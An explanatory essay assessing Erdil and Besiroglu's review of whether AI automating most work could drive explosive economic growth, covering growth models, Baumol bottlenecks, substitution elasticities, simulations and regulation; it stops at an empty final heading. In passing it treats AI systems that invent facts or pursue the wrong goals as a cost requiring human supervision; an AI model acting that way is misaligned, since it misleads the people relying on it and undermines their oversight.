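# Erdil and Besiroglu's review of explosive growth from AI, and how it answers the objection from slow adoption

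## What did the review ask, and how did it reach its verdict?

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, reviews the economic arguments about what would happen to world growth if AI could do the work that people are now paid to do. They published it in September 2023, when both were at Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, and last revised it in July 2024. According to the notes to Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*, both are still convinced that explosive growth is coming. They now also have a commercial interest in the idea, because they have left Epoch to found Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work.

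The review builds on Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a long report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which later also supported the review. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, and Davidson asked whether it could grow by 30% a year before 2100. Davidson drew on theories of very long-run growth and on standard models in which machines replace workers. Davidson also made an appeal to ignorance, arguing that growth has sped up before for reasons nobody fully understands, so it would be odd to rule out another acceleration. In a shorter summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Davidson put the chance of AI-driven explosive growth this century at 10% or more. That figure combined a chance of over 30% that human-level AI arrives in time with a chance of over a third that explosive growth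 then follows. Erdil and Besiroglu keep the growth models, drop the appeal to ignorance as a separate argument, and spend most of their effort quantifying the objections.

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as at least one year in which gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year, exceeds 130% of its highest earlier level. They compare it with the highest earlier level so that a rebound from a disaster doesn't count. They use the GWP figures that statistical agencies publish, provided the agencies measure output at least as well as the best ones do today.

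The question is also conditional. The review assumes AI that can do most or all paid work and asks what would follow, without trying to show that such AI will arrive. This is a large assumption. In *The Great Inflection?*, a spring 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy, Besiroglu had in mind systems that could run companies, design and carry out experiments, and direct films.

### Three arguments for explosive growth

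Economists call an input accumulable if reinvested output can increase it. Machines are accumulable because a firm can use its profits to buy more of them, but labour no longer is. For most of history it was, because more food fed more people, who had more ideas, which produced more food. In Davidson's account, growth accelerated while this feedback loop lasted and levelled off after about 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. AI that could replace workers would restore the loop, because output could be reinvested in computers that do the work.

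Erdil and Besiroglu put this into a model in which output is Y = AK^β. A is the level of technology and K is the stock of capital, which now includes the machines that do what workers used to do. The exponent β determines how much output rises with capital when technology is fixed. At β = 1, doubling capital doubles output; below 1, output less than doubles. Technology improves with research investment I, but each advance makes the next one harder, so the growth rate of A is proportional to I^λ / A^φ. For technology to grow at a constant rate, I^λ and A^φ must grow at the same rate, so technology grows λ/φ times as fast as research investment.

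If all investment grows at the same rate g, output grows at (λ/φ + β) × g. Growth accelerates when λ/φ + β > 1, because output then grows faster than investment, which makes the next round of investment larger still. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs more than doubles output.

For λ/φ, Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.32, from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues of how quickly ideas are getting harder to find in the United States. That leaves a low threshold of 0.68 for β, which means that doubling every factory, machine and AI worker would need to raise output by only about 60%. The usual assumption is 100%, on the grounds that one can always build a copy of a factory next to the original.

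The 0.32 figure is uncertain. In a later interview, Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu said that on a rough check the Bloom estimate rests on effectively three data points. But the argument can hold even if the figure is well off, because if β is 1, any positive return to research is enough. The argument fails if copying the factory yields much less than a second factory's output, for instance because both copies compete for the same scarce land. The condition also shows only that growth accelerates, not when this happens or how fast growth will be when the acceleration stops.

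Erdil and Besiroglu defend the model by arguing that it fits the historical record: growth sped up in the centuries when population followed food supply, and stopped speeding up once population growth slowed. The model also puts the ceiling on long-run growth near the fastest rate at which human populations grow, around 3% a year. They concede that the data for early centuries are poor and that other historians of growth give more weight to culture and institutions, factors that Erdil and Besiroglu treat as corrections to the model. Besiroglu told the podcast Hear This Idea that increasing returns was the most persuasive of the three arguments.

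The argument from digital workers does without new ideas altogether. Suppose technology stops improving, and the only change is that money can buy AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu fit a standard production function to US figures for 2019 (about $20 trillion of output, 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital). Ignoring wear and tear, they find that the economy's long-run growth rate is about

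1,262 × s / c^0.7

where s is the share of output that people save and invest, and c is the cost in dollars of an AI that does one person's work.

To estimate c, Erdil and Besiroglu start from the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. Nvidia's H100, the leading data-centre chip when they wrote, cost about $30,000, and they add another $30,000 for three years of electricity. Assuming the chip runs at 40% of its capacity, they arrive at about $15,000 per worker. At that price, the formula gives growth of roughly one and a half times the saving rate, so an economy that saves 20% of its output grows by 30% a year. Western countries have saved that much, and several East Asian countries have saved far more.

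The result depends heavily on the brain estimate. Carlsmith's higher figure of 10^16 operations a second raises the cost to $150,000. Growth then falls to about 0.3 times the saving rate, which is 6% a year for the economy that saves a fifth of its output and 30% only for one that saves everything. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth looks unlikely in that case at current prices. They reply that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, which would undo a tenfold difference in under a decade. Besiroglu later told Hear This Idea that AI workers could cost around $100,000 a year, given enough investment. That remark looks generous, because at that cost the formula requires a saving rate of about 75% for explosive growth.

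The estimate has other weaknesses. If equipment loses 30% of its value a year, the necessary saving rate doubles to 40%, which seems the fairer number because the cost estimate itself assumes a chip lasts only three years. The $15,000 also excludes a robot body and the effect of a surge in demand on chip prices. A deeper objection is that more workers need not make anyone richer, since doubling the population doubles output but leaves income per head unchanged. Erdil and Besiroglu partly agree, but answer that raising everyone to the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply output many times without any new invention, if resources allow.

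Their remaining argument, the most modest, is that AI could cause a large one-time rise in output as it takes over existing tasks, even if it never changes the long-run growth rate. Economists call this a level effect. A tenfold rise within about nine years would count as explosive growth, since it works out at 30% a year. The size of the rise would depend on how much the tasks left to people limit the rest of production. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument less robust than their other two and advise caution about relying on it where those fail.

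### Nine objections and their ratings

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to these arguments and judge how likely each one is to prevent explosive growth. They use "unlikely" to mean a probability of 10–33%, "very unlikely" to mean 1–10%, and "about as likely as not" to mean 33–66%.

| Objection | How it would prevent explosive growth | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Governments restrict the training or use of AI | Unlikely (10–33%) |
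| Inputs that cannot be accumulated | Land, energy or some other input runs short | Unlikely (10–33%) |
| Slow automation | The hardest tasks take decades longer than the easiest | Unlikely (10–33%) |
| Alignment difficulties | AI does not reliably do what its users intend, so people must supervise it | Unlikely (10–33%) |
| Mismeasurement | Growth happens but official statistics miss it | Unlikely (10–33%) |
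| Hard R&D | New ideas become too costly to find | Very unlikely (1–10%) |
| Preference for human-made goods | Buyers insist on human work | Very unlikely (1–10%) |
| Record of past technologies | AI turns out like electricity or computers, which did not speed up growth | Very unlikely (1–10%) |
| Physical limits | The laws of physics cap output | Very unlikely (1–10%) |

Erdil and Besiroglu's treatment of inputs that cannot be accumulated shows how they arrive at a rating. Growth rates rose roughly 30-fold after the start of farming, and then population became a bottleneck. From this history, they use a version of Laplace's rule, a formula for estimating the chance of an event from how often it has happened so far, to get a 40% chance that another bottleneck appears before growth rates rise another tenfold. They then look for what that bottleneck might be. Energy use could grow about a thousandfold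 before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, and built-up land covers only about 1.5% of habitable land. Factories and equipment take time to build, but China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, half the rate that explosive growth requires. They find no convincing candidate, so they lower the 40% to "unlikely".

Neither half of this is very strong. The 40% comes from a single bottleneck in a single history, and the search covers only the candidates that Erdil and Besiroglu thought of, as they acknowledge by listing neglected factors among their open questions. Still, it is fair to expect an objector who names a specific resource to explain why nobody could find more of it or a substitute.

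The review gives physical limits a lower rating because they are so far off. It estimates that the Earth could support enough computation for 10^17 simulated workers, about ten million times the present population. The objection that R&D is hard also gets a low rating because it only weakens the argument from increasing returns, while the argument from digital workers already assumes no technological progress.

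### From nine ratings to one verdict

No single objection gets more than a one-in-three chance of succeeding. Nine of them together are another matter. Erdil and Besiroglu do not multiply their ratings out, but the scale makes it easy to do. If the objections were independent of one another, the chance that none of them blocks explosive growth would be the product of the chances that each one fails:

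- With every rating at the bottom of its range: 0.90^5 × 0.99^4, or about 57%.
- With every rating at the top: 0.67^5 × 0.90^4, or about 9%.
- With every rating at its midpoint: 0.785^5 × 0.945^4, or about 24%.

The verdict in the review is that explosive growth, given AI that can do nearly all work, is "about as likely as not". That is possible under independence, but only towards the favourable end of the ratings. At the midpoints it is out of reach. (Mismeasurement is a special case, since it would hide the growth without stopping it. Leaving it out raises the midpoint figure to about 30%, still short of 33%.)

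The difference comes from correlation between the objections. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that they tend to succeed or fail together, because several of them depend on how much large numbers of capable AI systems can achieve, which is unknown. If these systems can achieve a great deal, they help to find ways around scarce inputs, investors pay to automate the remaining tasks, and governments give up a lot by holding the technology back. If they can achieve little, all of those pressures weaken. Some objections also depend on a second unknown, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. A low value would strengthen both the objection from alignment and the one from human-made goods.

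The logic is sound. When objections overlap, the failure of one makes the others more likely to fail too, so the chance that all nine fail is higher than the product of their separate chances of failing. In the extreme case, where the other objections could succeed only if the most likely one did, the midpoint figure would rise from 24% to 78.5%. The verdict lies between these figures, but Erdil and Besiroglu don't estimate how strong the correlation is, so their move from "probably not" to "about even" is a matter of judgment.

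Explosive growth might not happen even if none of the nine listed objections blocks it. An unlisted obstacle may turn up, or the growth models may fail so far outside the conditions they were built for. Erdil and Besiroglu give the second possibility as a reason against high confidence. They also rate whether each objection would be decisive, whereas Clancy argued that no single bottleneck would be enough to prevent explosive growth but that many could add up to do so, with data short in one industry, time in another and permits in a third. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that the objections could matter more in combination, but their table has no row for the combined effect of many small delays.

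Erdil and Besiroglu call any credence in explosive growth below 20% unreasonably low, given AI that can do most or all tasks. Clancy's estimate of 10% to 20% is almost entirely below that minimum, while Davidson's, at over a third, is well above it. The minimum depends on the same judgment about correlation as their verdict, because the lower half of the range under independence extends well below 20%.

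The review is also not quite consistent about what the even odds refer to. In the introduction, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation *and* subsequent explosive growth this century at about even. In the discussion, they give similar odds for explosive growth *if* the automation happens, and they say in a footnote that they do not argue the unconditional case. If the conditional chance is at most 66%, the automation must have at least a 76% chance of happening for the two together to have a 50% chance. Epoch AI's summary of the review, *Explosive Growth from AI*, follows the introduction and puts the odds at "perhaps slightly better than even".

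Besiroglu's estimates from the debate with Clancy would fit the range in the review. In spring 2023, Besiroglu gave an 80% chance that AI of this kind would arrive this century and a 65% chance of explosive growth if it did, which multiply to 52%. The debate used a stricter definition of explosive growth, at ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade, while the review requires one year. By the end of the debate, Besiroglu was recommending anything from 25% to 75%. Besiroglu later gave Hear This Idea a figure of about three-quarters, somewhat above the review's range.

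Erdil and Besiroglu describe their review as "perhaps not very balanced". They searched harder for reasons why explosive growth might fail than for reasons why it might happen, so the long list of objections can make failure look more likely than they believe it is. But they also became more sympathetic to the idea as they worked, and they warn that they may have dealt with some objections rather briefly as a result.

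## Can the tasks that AI does not do hold back the whole economy?

A Baumol bottleneck, named after the economist William Baumol, is an essential task whose productivity is hard to raise, so it limits total output however productive the other tasks become. If AI did 90% of the world's work at almost no cost, the other 10% could still determine how fast the economy grows.

In the debate with Besiroglu, Clancy used a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones to explain the problem. In the model, inventing enough new technology for 2% growth requires a huge number of tasks, and inventors have to complete all of them. Suppose machines take over half of the tasks and finish them instantly. If the people who used to do those tasks stop working, invention goes no faster, because the other half takes as long as before. If they retrain and move to the remaining tasks,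 each task has twice the staff and takes half the time, so automating half the work of invention at most doubles its speed.

The model also explains why a century of automation did not speed up growth. Suppose machines take over 1% of tasks each year, which frees 1% of the workforce for the remaining tasks, while every task needs 1% more hours because ideas are getting harder to find. The two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2%. The objection is strong because it fits the historical record and doesn't depend on AI being weak. In this model, growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or reaches 100% of tasks, and Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth would most likely require one or the other.

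### How large a gain do the bottlenecks allow?

Erdil and Besiroglu answer with a model of the same family. Output is

Y = A × (∫ I_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

where I_i is the input to task i, A is productivity, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and tasks depend on one another. The further ρ falls below zero, the tighter the bottlenecks.

Start with one unit of input on every task and set A to 1, so that output is also 1. Now let AI supply unlimited input to all tasks except a share f. Because ρ is negative, an unlimited quantity raised to the power ρ is zero, so the automated tasks drop out of the sum. If people stay where they are, output rises to f^(1/ρ). If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of these gets 1/f times as much input, which multiplies output by a further 1/f. The full gain is

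f^(1/ρ) × 1/f = f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

Output rises 100-fold (10 × 10) when f = 10% and ρ = −1, and eightfold (2 × 4) when f = 25% and ρ = −2.

Clancy's example is the extreme case of this formula, in which no amount of one task makes up for a shortage of another. The gain is then exactly 1/f, which is twofold when people still do half the tasks and tenfold when they do a tenth. Clancy's arithmetic and the review's reply are therefore compatible, and the disagreement is about how small f becomes and how quickly.

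The table applies the formula to the two cases above, to the values that Erdil and Besiroglu consider realistic for work that people want other people to do (f of 5–10% and σ of 0.7), and to a lower elasticity of 0.3.

| Share of tasks left to people (f) | σ | Gain if displaced workers move | Gain if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.33 (ρ = −2) | 8-fold | 2-fold |
| 10% | 0.5 (ρ = −1) | 100-fold | 10-fold |
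| 10% | 0.7 | about 2,200-fold | about 215-fold |
| 5% | 0.7 | about 22,000-fold | about 1,100-fold |
| 10% | 0.3 | about 27-fold | about 2.7-fold |
| 5% | 0.3 | about 72-fold | about 3.6-fold |

The last column matters a lot in the pessimistic rows. If accountants cannot become electricians or nurses, an eightfold gain shrinks to a twofold one, which is far too little to sustain 30% annual growth for long. Erdil and Besiroglu give both formulas but tabulate only the larger gains. The actual gain is presumably somewhere in between, since some people would retrain and new workers could train for the remaining jobs from the start.

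The assumption of unlimited input is also optimistic. If AI adds only nine times the former input to each task, output can rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. In the 100-fold case, AI would have to supply about 90 times the former human input to reach half of the gain. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million simulated workers, far fewer than the human workforce.

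That shortage might not last. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), a survey of growth models, Trammell and Korinek put the capacity of Nvidia's chips in early 2026 at about 10 million virtual researchers and found that it had doubled roughly every ten months for six years. If that pace continued, there would be nine AI workers for each of the world's roughly 3.5 billion human workers in about ten years. That is far from certain, because chip production would have to grow more than a thousandfold unless chips or software became more efficient.

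### Does the evidence on elasticity fit the formula?

At f = 10%, lowering σ from 0.7 to 0.3 cuts the gain from about 2,200-fold to 27-fold, so the source of the estimate for σ matters. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on a 2020 study by Michael Knoblach and colleagues, which gives a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States. But that study measured how easily capital replaces labour, whereas σ in the formula is how easily the output of one task replaces the output of another.

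When wages rise, a firm can buy machines to do jobs that people used to do, or it can keep the same division of work and rely more on the tasks that machines already perform. Estimates of substitution between capital and labour include both responses, but only the second is substitution between tasks, so Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat these estimates as an upper bound on σ. They use 0.3, citing a literature survey with a mean of 0.3 and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They also point out that the share of American business income paid for computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. Falling prices have outweighed rising quantities, as one would expect if computing is a poor substitute for everything else.

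Estimates for capital and labour therefore cannot simply be applied to tasks, and doing so favours explosive growth. The error is large enough to matter, because Erdil and Besiroglu say that only a ρ below about −2 would block massive increases in output, and Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 means a ρ of about −2.3. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that ρ is that low, and Jones and Tonetti do not measure substitution between tasks directly either. Even a σ of 0.3 allows a 27-fold gain if people keep only a tenth of the tasks and can move into them. Low elasticity limits output most when workers cannot change tasks or when f is large.

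### Supervision, human-made goods and scarce resources

Two other objections in the review amount to claims about f. If AI systems invent facts or pursue the wrong goals, people have to check their work or make the key decisions, and Erdil and Besiroglu count those tasks as unautomated. They concede that misalignment could plausibly block explosive growth if it left 25% of tasks to people and σ were about one third.

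A preference for human-made goods works the same way. Chess programs beat every human player, but people still pay to watch human tournaments. Erdil and Besiroglu apply the formula to what consumers value instead of what firms produce, and show that measured output then rises in step with consumers' satisfaction, so the gains are the same. They again try f = 25% and σ = 1/3, but this time they conclude that the resulting eightfold gain would be enough for explosive growth if it arrived in less than a decade. Both conclusions can be right, depending on how long the gain takes, so in the pessimistic cases the formula does little to show whether growth would be explosive.

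Erdil and Besiroglu's preferred values imply a gain of three to four orders of magnitude, roughly as much as world output has grown since the Industrial Revolution. They argue that much of that growth came from automation, so anyone who had expected a preference for human work to limit growth over the past two centuries would have been badly wrong. That is a fair point about the past, but the 5–10% figure is still their own guess. Jones and Tonetti list work that people seem likely to keep doing for decades, such as calming an elderly patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten. Only some of these jobs depend on a preference for people, and automating the others requires better robots.

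Land and energy could be bottlenecks even if AI did every task. Erdil and Besiroglu went below their 40% estimate because there is physical room for output to grow about a hundredfold, even if nobody learned to use land and energy more efficiently. They calculate that this is enough for explosive growth if the transition to full automation takes 20 years or less.

Trammell and Korinek reach a similar view through a different argument. Natural resources account for less than 5% of world income, and that share is not noticeably rising. If it stayed at 5% after full automation, long-run growth would be 20 times the rate of technological progress, compared with about 1.5 times when machines account for a third of income. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the share stays constant. If nothing could replace land, land's share would rise as machines multiplied, and growth would eventually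 stall.

### Hammond's critique

Two months after the review appeared, Samuel Hammond responded to it in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). He expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but thinks the review's models assume most of what they are meant to prove.

One complaint, from Hammond, is that adding more and more AI researchers must bring diminishing returns, just as an almost unlimited supply of migrant labour keeps wages low in Qatar. The review puts the returns to research at 0.32, a figure it takes from a study by Bloom and colleagues. According to the same study, the productivity of American research halves every 13 years. Hammond expects the returns to drift towards zero without a major breakthrough.

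The review answers part of this well. The 0.32 already allows for ideas getting harder to find, and the argument from digital workers does not depend on it. The Qatar comparison leaves out that reinvested output would fund the buildings and equipment that the new workers use. Trammell and Korinek also report far higher returns in the industries that matter most for AI: about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for software, if progress there did not depend on other industries. But if the economy-wide figure fell to zero, the review would lose its comfortable margin, because growth could then accelerate only if doubling machines and AI workers more than doubled output.

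Hammond also argues that increasing returns in one place need not add up across an economy. New York becomes more productive when talented people move there, but the places they leave become less productive. A pizzeria can reinvest its profits in better ways of making pizza, but those ideas may not help once its customers want hamburgers. Newer growth theories include such effects, so in them a bigger population no longer leads to ever faster growth.

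Erdil and Besiroglu can't dismiss this objection, and they list rival theories of growth among their open questions. But these theories only partly weaken the case for explosive growth. In several of those that Trammell and Korinek survey, automating research doesn't raise the growth rate, for example because experiments have to follow one another or because inventors won't invest in products that rivals will soon overtake. Growth still accelerates in these theories if machines also do the work of production and technology improves at a steady rate, because machines can build more machines.

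Hammond's remaining argument is that households spend a growing share of their budgets on services that still need people, because televisions have become cheap while health care and child care have become expensive. Machines can already pour coffee, but baristas in Washington earned $17.47 an hour plus tips when Hammond wrote, because richer customers want a person to serve them. Hammond adds that somebody has to buy what the machines make, and even rich people have only 24 hours a day to enjoy it.

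The level-effect formula already allows for this shift. As automated goods become unlimited, spending shifts entirely to tasks done by people, yet output still rises by the factors in the table. Investment also counts towards GWP, so consumers need not buy everything themselves. The barista example is a harder problem because it suggests that f isn't fixed. If people want more human service as they grow richer, the share of tasks reserved for humans could rise during the boom, and the review only covers tastes for the work that exists today.

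The two sides disagree less than it seems. Hammond struggles to imagine growth of 30% "on a sustained basis", whereas the review's threshold is a single year at that rate.

### Epoch's simulation

The formula gives the size of a gain but not how the economy reaches it. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) tries to show this by simulating the whole economy. Investment in chips and research increases the available computing power, which lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. An imaginary planner decides how much to invest so that people's consumption is worth as much as possible over time. Tasks depend on one another as they do in the review, with ρ = −0.65.

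Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the simulation can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth crosses the 30% threshold when about 50–70% of tasks are automated. They then added three frictions at once: developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors who see an even chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and displaced workers who never move to other tasks. Growth was still 12% with 40% of tasks automated and became explosive around full automation.

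These results suggest that bottlenecks can ease before the last task is automated. But they are weaker evidence than they seem, because the ρ of −0.65 is roughly the midpoint of the capital–labour range that the review uses, so *GATE* has the same problem as that range. Potlogea and Ho say that even much tighter bottlenecks usually fail to prevent large accelerations, which lessens this concern. However, the model also leaves out the time that firms need to adopt new technology and the robots needed for manual work.

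*GATE*'s near-term forecasts are plainly wrong. In its default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The run also puts the best level of AI investment in 2025 at $25 trillion, while *GATE*'s starting estimate of actual spending was about $200 billion a year. Potlogea and Ho take this gap as some evidence that the world invests too little, but admit they cannot fully explain it. The early boom depends on this investment, and the model is a poor guide to how fast real investors move because it assumes a planner who knows exactly what each dollar of computing will achieve.

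### The weak-links model

Jones and Tonetti make the strongest recent case on the other side. Charles Jones, who helped build the model Clancy described, now calls the unautomated tasks "weak links". With σ at 0.3, unlimited free software would raise American output by less than 1%, because software makes up only about 2% of it. Automating all the mental work people could do remotely, about a third of the economy, would raise output by 18%.

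These figures are for an economy where nobody changes jobs. If the displaced workers doubled the number of people in the remaining human jobs, the same equations would give a gain of about 48%. That is still far from the review's numbers, mostly because two-thirds of the economy would remain unautomated, whereas the review is about AI that can do nearly everything.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, this time letting workers move between tasks and letting automation speed up research. They base the simulation on American data since 1950. If machines continue to improve at the pace typical of American business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential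 tasks always need people. Income cannot literally become infinite, but growth in this scenario must pass 30% on the way there.

So Jones and Tonetti's model, the leading model of bottlenecks, also predicts explosive growth this century in its fast scenario. It differs from the review mainly on how soon machines will take over the last human tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow, and so predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040.

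The model's numbers are also less solid than its logic. Jones and Tonetti had no direct record of when machines took over each task, so they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate the dates. If machines actually took over tasks half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They label the paper preliminary, and its forecasts have changed between versions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) describes a version in which output is 4% higher by 2040, while Bayesian Investor reports growth of 13% by that year in the fast scenario.

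We can use their estimate of past automation to work out how fast AI would have to automate tasks. Since 1950, machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks in American business each year. With σ at 0.3, the level-effect formula gives productivity growth of about 2.4% a year at that pace, close to what happened. For output to grow by 30% in a year at the same σ, with machines plentiful and workers free to move, people's share of tasks would have to shrink by about 17%, for instance from 10% of all tasks to 8.3%, which is ten times the historical pace. At the review's preferred σ of 0.7, a fall of about 8% would be enough.

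## Could delay or regulation spread the gains over too many years?

Explosive growth is defined by a yearly rate, so it depends on how quickly a gain arrives as well as on its size. At 30% growth a year, output takes ln F / ln 1.3 years to rise by a factor of F, which is about 8 years for an eightfold gain, 18 for a 100-fold gain and 29 for a 2,200-fold gain. A gain that arrives within this time must include at least one year of growth of 30% or more. A slower gain can still include such a year, but only if much of the gain falls in a few years.

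To illustrate how delay could block explosive growth, Erdil and Besiroglu imagine a 10,000-fold rise in GWP spread evenly over 80 years. Output would grow about 12% a year, doubling every six years. That is four times the average growth rate since 1900, but too slow to meet their definition of explosive growth.

### The gap between easy and hard tasks

Automation could be slow because some tasks need far more computation or data than others. AI might take over office work early but need decades more to run a kitchen or a building site. Erdil and Besiroglu consider general-purpose robotics the most plausible cause of such a delay, and they find this objection more compelling than most. Epoch AI says one of the strongest arguments against explosive growth is that automation could take a century or more.

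Erdil and Besiroglu first reply that the gap between AI's first noticeable effect on the economy and full automation is probably not wide enough to spread the gains over too many years. The largest plausible estimate they know of is about ten orders of magnitude of training computation, which they think the world would cross in 30–40 years at the slowest.

Erdil and Besiroglu don't show the calculation, but we can check it roughly using rates they cite elsewhere. Ten orders of magnitude is about 33 doublings. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, cheaper hardware alone would take about 83 years to close the gap. Two estimates for computer vision suggest that the computation needed for the same performance also halves every 9 to 16 months as software improves. Together, the two trends would close the gap in 19 to 29 years, even if spending stayed flat. The reply therefore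 depends mostly on software continuing to improve at this pace for decades.

It also measures the gap only in computation, but the objection is about data too. Language models learned from text that people had already written, and no comparable stock of recordings exists for physical work. A period of 30–40 years is also not short enough by itself to produce explosive growth, because a 100-fold gain spread evenly over that period means growth of only 12–17% a year.

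### Would most of the growth come at the end?

The second reply is that most of the gain would come late. Automating the first few tasks raises output only a little, because the remaining tasks still limit it, but automating the last few removes those limits. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that steady automation would bring slow growth at first and extremely fast growth towards the end, even if the whole process took much longer than 40 years.

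An example that is not in the review illustrates how well this reply works. Suppose AI takes over 1% of today's tasks each year. Assume also that ρ = −1, that input to the automated tasks is unlimited, and that displaced workers can move freely to the remaining tasks. Output is then proportional to 1/f², where f is the share of tasks left to people. Growth is 2% in the first year and only 4% after 50 years. It passes 30% in the 93rd year, when f falls from 8% to 7% and output rises by a factor of (8/7)², or 1.31.

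If AI takes over tasks slowly and stops when people still do 10% of them, growth peaks at 21% and never becomes explosive. Growth does become explosive if AI moves at the same pace but eventually takes over every task, or if it still leaves 10% to people but moves twice as fast. So a delay and a bottleneck can together block explosive growth even when neither would alone.

The result depends on σ:

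| σ | Growth in the first year | Share of tasks left when growth passes 30% | Peak growth if automation stops at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4% | about 6% | 15% |
| 0.5 (ρ = −1) | 2.0% | about 8% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 3.4% | about 13% | 37% |

At 0.7, the value Erdil and Besiroglu prefer, the remaining 10% no longer prevents explosive growth. But the assumption of unlimited input favors their conclusion. Their own chart of this effect caps the gain from full automation at 100-fold. With that cap, ρ = −1 and nobody changing jobs, growth exceeds 30% only in the last three years of the century. Under those conditions, leaving 3% of tasks unautomated would be enough to prevent growth above 30%.

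The pace of automation matters even more. If AI takes over 1% of *today's* tasks each year, it automates a growing share of the remaining tasks, reaching an eighth a year when 8% are left. If AI instead kept to the historical pace of about 1.7% of the *remaining* tasks a year, growth in the example would stay at 3.5%.

The second reply therefore assumes that automation does not slow down as the tasks get harder, which is the point in dispute. The best defence of this assumption is that the last tasks would be so valuable that investors would spend heavily to automate them. That spending would probably keep automation from slowing if money can solve the problem, but this is less likely if automating the tasks requires a new idea or a decade of trials.

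### The time it takes to build

Even if AI could do a job, somebody would have to build the chips, power stations and robots. Erdil and Besiroglu model this by letting actual investment follow intended investment with a lag. If the economy would grow at rate g without the lag, it grows at

(η/2) × (√(1 + 4g/η) − 1)

where 1/η is the length of the lag. When the lag equals 1/g, growth falls to about 62% of g. They consider this a minor reduction that one can safely ignore, given how uncertain their other numbers are.

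Delay matters more near the threshold for explosive growth, where it reduces 30% growth to less than 19%. Erdil and Besiroglu expect a lag of a few years. With a three-year lag, an economy needs an underlying growth rate of 57% to reach 30%, and each further year of lag adds nine percentage points. In the argument from digital workers, the necessary saving rate rises from 20% to about 38%, so the argument works only at East Asian levels of saving, with little room for other setbacks.

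Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to help with the building, so they think the world could grow at twice China's peak rate of 15%. The comparison is useful but generous, because China was catching up. It could copy existing technology and buy machines from countries that already made them, which the world as a whole can't do.

### How regulation could slow AI down

Governments could cause the same kind of delay on purpose. Erdil and Besiroglu describe three routes:

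- Governments could restrict large training runs. Runs beyond about 10^27 operations need so much hardware that inspectors could find them, at least for some time.
- They could ban particular uses, for example in courtrooms or in hospitals without human supervision.
- They could use intellectual property law to keep developers from training on certain data, which would make AI less profitable and discourage investment.

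Besiroglu told Hear This Idea that limits on computation had the best chance of working, because one company makes the most advanced chip-making machines and more or less one other makes the chips. Such limits would also have to come early, before AI had shown how much wealth it could create. Besiroglu expected regulation to delay explosive growth by "multiple years" but not to prevent it.

Erdil and Besiroglu give several reasons for this. Governments would be giving up a rise in output of several orders of magnitude, and rivals who feared each other's armies would be tempted to break any agreement. Training also requires less computation over time. At the rates of software progress above, a system that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take 180 to 10,000 times fewer in ten years. A fixed limit on training computation would soon stop very little, and lowering it over time would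 require inspectors to monitor ever smaller computers. In the long run, they note, human-level AI might need no more energy or data than a person does, and controlling it would be like keeping track of every child born in the world.

The falling cost of training is a good argument against relying on training limits for decades. It is a much weaker argument against bans on particular uses, because cheaper training does not help a hospital hide that software is treating its patients. Licensing boards and courts already police who may do such work. A ban of this kind is a Baumol bottleneck created by law, so whether it could prevent explosive growth depends on how many tasks it covers.

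In the worked example, if AI could automate all tasks at an even pace over 30–40 years, with ρ = −1, growth would pass 30% while people still did 20–27% of the tasks. To prevent explosive growth, laws would have to reserve roughly that share of tasks for people, which is far more than therapy and trials account for.

Pressure to repeal such laws would also grow. Opening 1% of all tasks to AI raises output by only 2% at the start, but by 23% once people do only 10% of tasks. But by then the people in the protected jobs would earn most of the economy's income, so they would have a strong reason to oppose repeal.

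Partial regulation also matters less for world output than one might think. If half the world economy restricts AI and grows at 3% a year while the other half grows at 35%, world growth starts at 19%. It passes 30% within about seven years, as the fast half comes to make up most of the total. By then the fast half has grown eightfold. If AI could raise output only eightfold, the boom would end just as GWP growth reached the 30% threshold.

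### Nuclear weapons and smuggled machines

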